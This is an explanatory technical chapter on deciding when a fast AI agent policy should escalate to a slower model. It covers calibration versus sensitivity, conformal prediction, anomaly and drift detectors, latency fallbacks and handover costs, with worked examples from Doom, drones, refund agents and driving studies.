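According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), most skill libraries don't re-test a stored procedure before using it. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that takes less work than re-testing. It lists what each skill assumes about its surroundings, such as a web address or a software version, and checks only the assumptions that affect how the skill runs. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. The monitor raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed,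 whereas a simpler one that checked every value had a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. With the strongest language model, it caught 76 per cent of known changes. Telling the repairing model which assumption had failed raised its first-attempt success rate from 10 to 78 per cent.

The refund window would pass this check if the policy existed only in a manager's email. Continuous review by the slow model catches more. When Kim and colleagues froze their table and stopped the language model from replacing plans, the average success rate on one task was 24 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the full system. That review uses tokens, which reduces the saving the routines were meant to provide.

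### How to measure the routine share

None of these experiments measured the share of routine decisions in a live product. ReDAct and ReflexGrad each sent about 15 per cent of steps to the slow model or process, but those figures depend on budgets and thresholds that their designers chose. The share of requests that reuse a stored plan depends on how loosely the system matches requests to plans.

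A company could measure the share of routine decisions directly by running the slow model at randomly chosen steps, whatever the fast policy's confidence, and recording both choices. Steps where the two agree are routine for a gate's purposes, since escalating them would not have changed the choice, even if both were wrong. If the true share is about 85 per cent, some 1,200 sampled decisions would estimate it to within two percentage points. At a cent per call, that costs $12.

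Where the choices differ, the company needs to know whether the slow model's choice leads to a better result. It could pick at random which choice to carry out at those steps, then compare how the cases end, since a bad step may cause harm several turns later. This comparison is the most demanding part, because detecting a rise in successful cases from 90 to 91 per cent would take about 13,500 cases in each group. The company should also weight decisions by what an error would cost, because a few refund disputes may carry most of the possible loss. It would have to repeat the sampling regularly, since a new product or policy can turn a routine decision into a hard one.

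## Whether the fast policy can tell when it is failing

Random sampling shows how often a fast policy goes wrong, but a gate has to assess each decision before the outcome is known. It needs a signal that differs between right and wrong decisions. Designers usually try the fast policy's own confidence first, and how useful it is depends on two separate properties, calibration and sensitivity.

### Calibration and sensitivity

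The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts decisions into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

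Sensitivity is how well a policy's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 8 right decisions | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in the 2 wrong decisions | 0.80 | 0.50 |
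| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.178 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Policy A is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating, because any threshold escalates either all ten decisions or none. Policy B has a worse ECE and Brier score, but a threshold of 0.55 escalates exactly its two mistakes.

A company can repair B's calibration afterwards by using past results to learn how often decisions with a confidence of 0.60 are correct. This doesn't change how the decisions rank by confidence, so it can't help A. Calibration still matters when the threshold comes from costs, as in Chow's rule, because the rule compares a probability with a cost. Roitman notes that an overconfident model makes errors without calling the slow model, while an underconfident one calls it unnecessarily.

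Real models resemble B surprisingly often. In *TypedBench* (2026), a commercial decision model was underconfident on every question in one set, but its confidence ranked its errors at least as well as any other model's did.

### A test in Doom

Bailo tested whether sensitivity predicts how much a gate gains. In the video game Doom, a fast model received a text description of the situation every half second and chose a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. For an offline test, with the game stopped and no time limit, Bailo took 600 of these decisions from 42 games. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers. The slow model, Qwen3.6, got 69 per cent right by itself.

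The table shows four of the nine fast models that had no training on the game. The last two columns give the results of escalating the least confident 30 per cent of decisions.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with the gate | Gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
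| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The two most accurate untrained models, Kev and Strands Decider, gained nothing over random escalation. The base version of Laya came close to the 0.76 that a perfect gate would have reached by escalating only Laya's mistakes. The rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random escalation was 0.87 across all nine models, each tested with the options in both fixed and shuffled order.

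Bailo had picked the best model and escalation rate on the same questions used to measure the gain, which inflates it. To correct this, Bailo split the games in half 500 times, choosing the model and rate on one half and measuring the gain on the other. The gain fell to +0.13, or +0.08 with shuffled options. The pair did not reliably beat the slow model alone, so the gate's benefit was roughly matching the slow model's accuracy with 30 per cent of the calls.

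Laya's confidence was useful because it differed between kinds of situation. It was high in fights, where Laya was right 98 per cent of the time, and low when the right move was to leave, which Laya never chose. Within one kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, so it identified the kinds of situation that Laya handled badly but not the individual mistakes. A team that already sends its hard kinds of request to the slow model by rule would gain little from such a signal.

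Escalation also helps less when the slow model makes the same mistakes as the fast policy. When Qwen3.6 answered without reasoning, 97 per cent of its errors were choices to collect an item, a bias the fast models shared, and the gain over random escalation halved. A fast model trained on Doom was right 86 per cent of the time, and escalating 30 per cent of its decisions to the weaker Qwen3.6 lowered that to 84 per cent.

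### Stated confidence

The network already computes probabilities, so using them takes no extra computation. ReDAct found that, in a language model, the probabilities of the action are more useful than those of the reasoning before it. But many commercial models don't provide probabilities, so designers ask the model to write down its confidence instead.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built a gate on this. Fast and slow thinking use the same language model.

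1. At each step, the model writes an action, a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an explanation of its doubts.
2. If c is at or above a threshold τ, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent carries out the action. If c < τ, it goes on to the next step.
3. The model reconsiders the action three times in parallel, each time with an instruction to address the doubts it wrote down.
4. Each candidate action scores the sum of the confidences of the answers that chose it, divided by three. The highest score wins.
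5. The agent keeps the confidence and the explanation in its record, where they can make later steps more cautious.

Suppose two of the three answers are "open the fridge", with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and the third is "open the cabinet", with 0.95. The fridge scores 0.53 and the cabinet 0.32, so the two answers that agree outweigh the single most confident one.

The method raised success from 63.6 to 74.3 per cent on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, and from 29.3 to 42.9 per cent on 140 simulated shopping tasks. On ALFWorld it completed about 20 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, and failed about 5 that the ordinary agent completed. An agent that checked its action at every step succeeded on 66.4 per cent, which suggests that checking every step works less well than using a gate to decide when to check. But that agent also lacked the three parallel answers and the written doubts,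 so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

The threshold is hard to adjust finely. In a separate comparison, raising τ from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that opened the gate from 35.5 to 77.3 per cent, probably because the model keeps outputting the same few round values. Success rose from 87.9 to 92.1 per cent, and the number of model calls doubled.

Reconsidering can also create false confidence. Confidence often rose more during reflection in tasks that failed than in tasks that succeeded. The model began unsure, wrote a plausible but wrong justification, and then gave it a confidence of, for example, 0.9 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". A second gate that relied on the revised confidence would miss these cases. Chen and colleagues found in System1-Arena that more thinking can worsen calibration.

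Zhang and colleagues also report that stated confidence is less informative in small models, such as those with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Many designers would want a model of that size as the fast policy.

### Disagreement between samples

Another approach is to run the fast policy several times and escalate to the slow model if the answers differ. The compute required grows with the number of runs. If the fast policy is a decision model, it gives nearly the same probabilities each time it reads the same input, so the designer has to vary the input, for instance by shuffling the options.

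Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem either, because models share weaknesses. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems on 19,663 situations from agents' tasks. They asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. In 141 situations, all 14 competent systems got every fact right and still chose a wrong action. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such situations. A gate that calls the slow model only when the fast models disagree about the facts would miss all 141. Comparing their actions might not help either, since the models might choose the same wrong one.

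### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into a rule with a guaranteed success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, asks a person for help when the model can't narrow its options to one.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
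2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 example situations with known right answers. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model found the right answer surprising.
3. To succeed in at least 85 per cent of cases, they take the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, which is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉. Call it q̂.
4. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
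5. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose.

If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all 401, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, just over 85 per cent. In those cases the set contains the right answer, and the robot either acts on it or asks about it.

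If q̂ were 0.72 for the refund agent, the set would contain every option with a probability of at least 0.28. In the double-charge case, refunding had a probability of 0.48 and asking had 0.31, so both would be in the set and the agent would escalate. In the cracked-kettle case, refunding had 0.97, so it would be the only option in the set and the agent would pay the refund.

The guarantee covers the success rate but doesn't limit the escalation rate. With a target of 75 per cent, a robot arm that sorted toy food completed 74 per cent of its tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help, but it asked a person for help at 58 per cent of steps. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 per cent, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model that favoured the options labelled D and E whatever they contained, it still met the target but asked for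 help in 86 per cent of cases. A fast policy with poor sensitivity would likewise meet any target by escalating nearly everything.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that agents often break:

- New cases must resemble the examples. A shop that changes its refund policy would need new ones.
- Cases must be independent, but an agent's action changes its next situation. KnowNo deals with this by scoring whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gave to a right step anywhere in the task.
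- The helper must always choose correctly. If a slow model replaces the person, its mistakes add to the 15 per cent.
- The text must describe the surroundings completely, and the robot must carry out the chosen step successfully.

Even when all of these hold, 85 per cent is an average, and success on a rare kind of request could be much lower. Labelling the 400 examples took Ren and colleagues one and a half hours for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. They also compared KnowNo with sampling the model's answer under 20 different prompts, which took 20 times as long. In some situations none of the 20 answers was right, so no threshold could recover the right one.

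### Anomalies and lack of progress

A fast policy can be confident and still fail, but signals other than its confidence can reveal these failures. Anomaly detectors compare the current situation or behavior with a record of normal runs. For robots, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen and fail in a familiar one, so VLA-FAIL also checks whether the robot's successive movement plans are consistent, and either check can raise the alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from successful runs and varies it during the task, because even a normal run looks more irregular at some moments than at others.

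Signs of no progress are simpler. Besides low confidence, Bailo's Doom gate has four triggers, and each needs only a counter:

- Stuck: the player has barely moved for five seconds and no enemy is in sight.
- Blocked: the game could not carry out three of the last six commands.
- Loop: at least 80 per cent of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command.
- Novelty: the player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds.

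These triggers take almost no compute and don't depend on the fast policy's estimate of its own performance. But they fire late, three of them only after 5 to 15 seconds of wasted play.

Fixed checks can work sooner. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests three of them on agents that gather facts with software tools. The first recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results, the second confirms that the agent made every required call, and the third checks that each result has a form its tool can return. In one set of runs, the first check caught 60 per cent of failures and the first two together caught 96 per cent, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. An anomaly detector caught 54 per cent of failures in the same set and raised false alarms on 17 per cent of healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures of this kind, so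 a later set of 120 runs gives a fairer figure. There, the two checks caught 93 per cent of failures, again with no false alarms. The refund agent's hardest decisions have no answer that can be checked this way, but a program could still confirm that the agent looked up the order before paying.

### Detecting drift

A fast policy can also get worse slowly, with no single decision that looks wrong. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance:

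S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is how many standard deviations the latest measurement is above its normal average. The allowance κ offsets ordinary variation, and the sum S_t never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold θ.

Suppose the shop tracks the share of refund cases that customers reopen each day. On day 5, a supplier changes its packaging and new kinds of complaint begin to arrive. With κ = 0.5 and θ = 3:

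| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes on day 8, although no single day was even two standard deviations above normal.

A lower threshold detects drift sooner but raises more false alarms. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, θ = 3 gives a false alarm about every 120 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 6 days on average. With θ = 5, false alarms come about every 930 days and detection takes about 10 days. The higher threshold is worth the extra delay unless each day of drift does serious harm.

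These figures require a known normal distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that this is impractical for the free-form text that language models read and write. Dubey's anomaly detector avoids the problem by learning from healthy runs to predict the next step's text features, token uncertainty and action data. It uses the size of the prediction error as z and sets θ so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5 per cent, would raise an alarm. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and collecting the data takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

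The detector was best at catching loops, finding between 48 and 100 per cent of them depending on the set of runs. It caught at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent had retrieved the wrong document. It also missed gradual drift away from the agent's goal, perhaps because each step was still predictable from the last. When Dubey fitted the detector to an agent running one language model and then used it on an agent running another, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Refitting it to the second agent restored the AUROC to 0.89. A company that changed its fast policy would therefore have to refit such a detector each time.

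### Confident mistakes

A confidence gate cannot catch errors that the fast policy makes with high confidence, and such errors are common. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the decision models made between 10 and 30 per cent of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the shop's threshold of 0.90 would let those errors through. Models that are overconfident on average still differ in how often they make such errors. According to *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), one version of Jev was overconfident on a group of hard tasks but rarely gave a confidence above 0.90 when it was unsure, so only 2.64 per cent of its answers above that level were wrong.

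A fast policy can be confidently wrong because its input is misleading. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev logs of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. With the logs alone, Jev's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.83. They then added a one-line summary that left out the latest change. Jev mostly repeated the outdated summary, even though the full log contradicted it, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. In logs with only two changes it was 0.26, meaning that Jev was usually more confident when it was wrong, so escalating its least confident answers to a slow model would catch fewer mistakes than escalating at random.

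Agents act on summaries like these. If an earlier step had wrongly recorded that the $20 refund in the double-charge case reached the customer, the refund agent's fast policy would probably treat the case as resolved. A slow model could catch the error, but only if the gate calls it. Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95 per cent of outdated summaries when it reasoned first, compared with 70 per cent for Jev. Giving Jev the option to hand the question to a stronger model made little difference. On ordinary decision questions, Jev chose that option for only 3 of its 40 errors.

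How a question is presented can also change the answer. Strands Decider often picked whichever option came first, so its accuracy fell from 59 to 38 per cent when Bailo shuffled the options in Doom. TypedBench found that rewording a question changed the commercial model's results by up to 24 points.

In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested how a web page's design influences agents built on three decision models, Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Liquid's d1. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store, choosing between two products in each of six categories. Each model made 600 shopping trips.

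| Page design | Share of choices that went to the target product |
|---|---|
| No nudge | 47–49% |
| Label claiming the highest customer satisfaction | 75–96% |
| Target product already selected | 97.5–99.9% |

Keeping a preselected product isn't necessarily a mistake, since either product satisfied the instructions, but the result shows that whoever designs the page can largely decide what such an agent buys. Escalation would not solve this. In an earlier experiment with the same shop, language-model agents that reasoned at length still kept the preselected product 86 per cent of the time and followed the label 98 per cent of the time. A better defence is to remove defaults and promotional labels before the agent reads the page, or to shuffle the options and escalate if the choice changes.

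### Which signals to combine

The evidence supports combining signals that take little compute and miss different failures. Fixed checks should come first, because they raise few false alarms and don't depend on the fast policy's confidence. Counters for loops and lack of progress catch many of the failures the checks miss. Confidence in the chosen action is worth adding if the company has measured its AUROC on its own decisions, with the options shuffled, and found it well above 0.5. If several fast policies are similarly accurate, Bailo's results support choosing the one with the highest AUROC.

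In Dubey's results, a language model acting as judge caught every case in which an agent's goal had changed but only 18 per cent of cases with corrupted tool results, while the anomaly detector caught all of the corrupted results in the same runs. Using more signals also produces more false alarms. If three independent signals each fire wrongly on 5 per cent of healthy runs, at least one would fire on 14 per cent of them. Dubey's learned combination of two detectors was no better than the stronger one alone on seven of eight datasets, so a second signal of the same kind may add little.

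The company can find confident mistakes with the random sample of slow-model calls it already uses to measure its routine share. A 2 per cent sample will catch only about 2 per cent of these mistakes as they happen, but it shows which kinds of decision produce them, so the company can send those kinds to the slow model by rule. A drift detector can then track how often the two models disagree. None of these experiments compared the whole combination with random escalation at the same rate.

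## What happens while the slow model thinks

After a trigger starts a call, the answer may take from a second to several minutes to arrive. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot. The three cloud models had median response times of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds, and a small model on a local graphics card took 1.26 seconds. One of the safety tests allowed half a second for a response. Delays can also grow during a session. Without caching, one model's response time rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85 seconds in late ones because the record it had to process kept getting longer.

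### What the agent can do in the meantime

| Option | Acceptable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing important changes during the call | Something changes and nobody reacts |
| Continue the last action | The action stays safe for the whole call | The action outlives the reason for it |
| Let the fast policy play on | The agent can undo the policy's mistakes | The situation is different when the answer arrives |
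| Hold a safe state | One exists and the agent can reach it in time | The task makes no progress |

Waiting works for the refund agent, and it can work for a robot arm if nothing else in the room moves. In *VLCP* (2026), a language model rewrites a robot arm's control program every 50 steps. Each rewrite takes a median of 18.8 seconds, so a 500-step attempt includes about three minutes of thinking.

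Moving to a safe state is the right choice when a mistake could injure someone, but the agent can't rely on a language model to get there. The humanoid study concludes that simple monitors on the robot itself must handle urgent stops. Some agents have no safe state they can reach quickly. A rover can brake and stand still, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

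The agent can also combine old advice with new information. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, did this for a robot that drives along sidewalks. Between 5 and 20 times a second, a fast planner proposes possible paths and scores them. A slower model that can read images looks at the camera view with the paths drawn on it and picks one. By the time its answer arrives, the robot has moved, so the system gives a bonus to whichever current paths most resemble the one the model picked. The bonus shrinks with the age of the advice, Δt:

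w = exp(−Δt / τ)

The constant τ is usually 3 to 5 seconds. With τ = 4, advice has a weight of 0.61 after 2 seconds and 0.14 after 8 seconds.

In simulation, this method kept the success rate above 80 per cent with delays of up to 5 seconds. When the robot held to the model's last choice instead, success fell sharply once the delay passed 2 seconds. Peng and colleagues had deliberately made the simulated planner faulty, so the test shows how well delayed advice can correct a bad planner. On recorded routine scenes from real streets, the planner's own choices were better than the model's. Speed also limits which model can give the advice. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at choosing paths but took a median of 8.1 seconds, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was nearly as accurate and took 1.7 seconds.

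### Thirty-three games of Doom

The closed-loop part of Bailo's Doom experiment tested the third option in the table. The fast model, Laya, kept playing in real time at two decisions a second while the slow model, Qwen3.6, reasoned. The gate called Qwen3.6 after three low-confidence decisions in a row or any of the four signs of no progress. Qwen3.6 then received the current picture and the recent history, wrote one thought and chose a command, which overrode Laya's choices when it arrived.

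In most versions, the command was binding until the game reported it done or impossible, the player took a burst of damage, or 45 seconds had passed. As a control, Bailo kept the gate but replaced the slow model with a fixed rule that always chose "explore". Each of the 11 variants played three games of three minutes on the same map, and none reached the exit.

| Variant | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths per game |
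|---|---|---|---|
| Laya alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Slow model, commands not binding | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Slow model, binding, called when unsure | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow model, binding, called on lack of progress | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Slow model, binding, all triggers | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed "explore" rule, all triggers | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The fixed rule covered as much ground as the best versions with a slow model, so most of the gain in exploration came from sticking to a command. The effect was clearer with the base version of Laya, which stood still for all three games on its own. With the gate, it visited 66 squares when the slow model chose the commands and 81 with the fixed rule.

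The slow model's commands were based on outdated information by the time they took effect. In the versions where commands were binding and Bailo had given the slow model some basic facts about the game, the median age of that information was 9 to 29 seconds, depending on the version. Laya made 18 to 58 further decisions in that time. The slow model was busy for 38 to 70 per cent of the game in these versions. In the one version with binding commands but without the facts, the median age was 6 seconds.

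The player died less often with the slow model than with the fixed rule, but three games per variant are too few to prove much. With all triggers, the player died 4 times with the slow model and 8 times with the rule. If the two were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39 per cent of the time. With the base version of Laya, the totals were 2 and 11. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time if deaths were independent, but one bad position can cause several. The rule was also in control for 77 per cent of decisions, compared with 26 per cent for the slow model, so it had more time to lead the player into danger. Failing to reach the exit in three games is also weak evidence against any single version, because one that succeeded in half of its games would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

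### The doors that were not locked

Bailo read every thought the slow model wrote. In the three versions that differed only in their triggers, commands failed 25 times, always because a closed door stopped the player. The game's report included a suggestion to open the door. The slow model did so once, and in 17 of the 25 cases it decided that the door needed a key. One thought began, "Blocked by a closed door. No key. I need to find one."

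The doors were ordinary. Bailo had told the slow model that some doors need keys, because on another map one does. The game's description shows that a door is closed but not whether it is locked, so the model couldn't check whether the hint applied to a given door. Without the hint, it never mentioned keys after a door failed to open, but it went back to collecting nearby items.

The same could happen to the refund agent. If its instructions warn that some customers claim twice, and the order record doesn't show earlier claims, the slow model may infer that an honest customer might be claiming twice. A designer can add earlier claims to the record or let the agent look them up, which takes only a moment.

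### Keeping every fallback reachable

A flying drone can't keep following a doubtful policy for 29 seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a method whose controller accounts for the slow model's delay in advance. The paper's drone delivers a package, and engineers have already defined recovery regions where it can land, such as an open field or a parking lot.

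1. Before the flight, the system turns descriptions of normal scenes into lists of numbers, using a small model that gives similar texts similar lists.
2. During the flight, an object detector describes what the camera sees. The system converts the description in the same way and compares it with the normal scenes. If the match is poorer than a threshold set from the normal scenes themselves, it raises an alarm.
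3. Meanwhile, the controller keeps planning a path to the destination and a path to each available recovery region. The recovery paths are identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the slow model should need.
4. After an alarm, the system calls the slow model and the drone flies the shared part of the recovery paths. It usually slows down, since that keeps more options open.
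5. The slow model decides whether the anomaly is harmless. If it is, the drone carries on to its destination. If not, the model picks a recovery region, and the drone can still reach it because the paths have not yet separated.

In one hardware test, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the slow model correctly had the drone land as planned. When another drone was on the landing spot, the model sent the first drone elsewhere.

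Simplex also keeps a safe state within reach, but its fallback is fixed. AESOP keeps several fallbacks available because the right one isn't known until the slow model answers. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within a fixed time if the model of its motion is accurate and the slow model answers within K steps.

The drone reached the region the slow model had chosen in all 500 simulated scenarios. With a planner that ignored the slow model's delay, it did so in 23 per cent of them, and with one that began planning a recovery only after the danger appeared, it did so in 15 per cent.

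The test counts a recovery as successful even if the slow model chose badly. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 with reasoning missed 11 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The simulation also assumed a maximum delay of 1.5 seconds. In timings from the drone's own computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 metres per second, it would have to keep its recovery options open for about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4, compared with about 4 metres for a 1.5-second delay. The method has no rule for an answer that arrives after K steps, so a designer would have to add a default.

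Some of the same researchers later had the slow models do their reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses slow models during normal flight to find possible landing places and list kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and stores the results. On the drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking the surroundings against the stored dangers took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds.

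On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of the stored check scored 0.90 on balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes), compared with 0.87 for asking the reasoning model o3-mini on the spot. But the check scored only 0.66 and 0.73 with two other models for comparing text, and a different one of the three did best in each test setting. FORTRESS can also miss a danger unlike any on its list, and the drone still has to fly safely for the second or so that planning takes.

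### How long a plan should bind

A plan that lasts longer covers more of the slow model's delay but relies on older information. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) measured this in a highway driving simulation, using GPT-5.4 mini as the slow model. Each plan has an expiry time, conditions that must stay true (such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car ahead), conditions that cancel it (such as a collision less than 2 seconds away) and a fallback action. Software checks the expiry time and conditions at every step. If the plan has expired or is no longer valid, the car takes the fallback action and the system requests a new plan.

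| Plan binds for | Delay the plan doesn't cover | Average speed | Rate of switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.07 s | 73.4 km/h | 2.5% |
| 2 s | 1.97 s | 70.2 km/h | 5.0% |
| 4 s | none | 68.7 km/h | 11.0% |
| 8 s | none | 67.1 km/h | 7.0% |
| 12 s | none | 50.0 km/h | 2.5% |

The figures imply that a call takes about 4 seconds, so each plan must stay in force at least that long to last until the next one arrives. If a plan is based on a scene 4 seconds old and then runs for 4 seconds, its information is 8 seconds old by the end. At 68.7 km/h, the car travels about 150 metres in that time. The conditions therefore matter more than the expiry time, and Qiu and Schotten credit them for the design's safety. There were no collisions at any setting, but each setting had only ten short runs, so the results are consistent with a true collision rate as high as 28 per cent.

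### Flapping between modes

Control can also switch back and forth too often, which engineers call flapping. It happens when the fast policy's confidence hovers near the gate's threshold. Each switch is a problem because the slow model has to read the record and the two models may be following different plans.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to leave a mode and another to return to it. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Suppose an agent's fast policy reports these confidences over ten steps:

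| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| One threshold, 0.90 | fast | slow | fast | slow | fast | slow | fast | fast | fast | fast |
| Two thresholds, 0.85 and 0.95 | fast | fast | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | fast | fast | fast |

With one threshold, control switches six times. With two, the slow model takes over when confidence falls below 0.85 and keeps control until confidence rises above 0.95, so control switches only twice. The slow model acts on four steps instead of three. If a handover costs 2 cents and a slow step costs 1 cent, the total falls from 15 cents to 8. The drawback is that the fast policy handles step 2 with a confidence of only 0.88. A wider gap between the thresholds would reduce switching further but keep the slow model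 in control for longer.

Bailo's gate, which opens only after three unsure decisions in a row, also prevents flapping. With a threshold of 0.90, it would never have opened in this example, even at the dip to 0.84.

An agent can avoid flapping by handing over only once. In *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent operates a computer until the uncertainty of one step exceeds a threshold, and a stronger agent then finishes the task. The threshold is easy to misjudge because a single step can trigger the handover. If 5 per cent of steps exceed it and steps are independent, 64 per cent of 20-step tasks will be handed over. *LEASH* therefore sets the threshold from the highest uncertainty score in each practice task.

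### What to hand over

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Handoff Tax* that giving the slow model everything that has happened so far can be the worst way to hand over a task. They started a cheap model on each of 500 real software bugs and switched to a strong model partway through. The results below cover only the runs that lasted long enough to switch. The cheap model's file edits stayed in place unless the strong model restarted from scratch.

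| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | Cost per task | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Hand over the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Hand over the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Hand over only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
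| Discard everything and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

With the full record, the strong model recovered less than half of the difference in quality. For the Claude pair, restarting was cheaper and better, even counting the cost of Haiku's wasted work. Opus alone needed 31 steps where Haiku needed 80, so the full record probably added the cost of having Opus read a lot of text it would never have written. For the GPT pair, a summary was the cheapest way to escalate, and restarting solved 15 more tasks per hundred at about $1.60 per extra task.

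The opposite was true when the strong model started and the cheap one finished. Haiku solved 65.6 per cent of tasks at 51 cents each with the full record, but 60.9 per cent at 59 cents with only the edited files. So an agent should pass on the slow model's reasoning when it hands control back to its fast policy, but consider leaving out much of the fast policy's reasoning when it escalates to the slow model.

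Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset points in each run rather than when a gate detected trouble, so their tasks include some that the cheap model would have solved. They also assumed that a restart does exactly as well as the strong model alone, which is reasonable for software, where an agent can restore the original files. A refund agent can't take back a payment or a message to a customer, so its slow model needs a complete list of the agent's past actions, though not necessarily the reasoning behind them.

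### Calling too late

Restarting looks attractive partly because agents often escalate late. In the ReDAct experiment, the small model became most uncertain late in failing episodes, after its mistakes had already led it into trouble. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when an agent should escalate a task partway through. In the notation used earlier for the gate's threshold, with B as the fast policy's probability of finishing correctly, n as the number of steps left and κ as the cost of each, the agent should escalate when

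B < q − c/L + nκ/L

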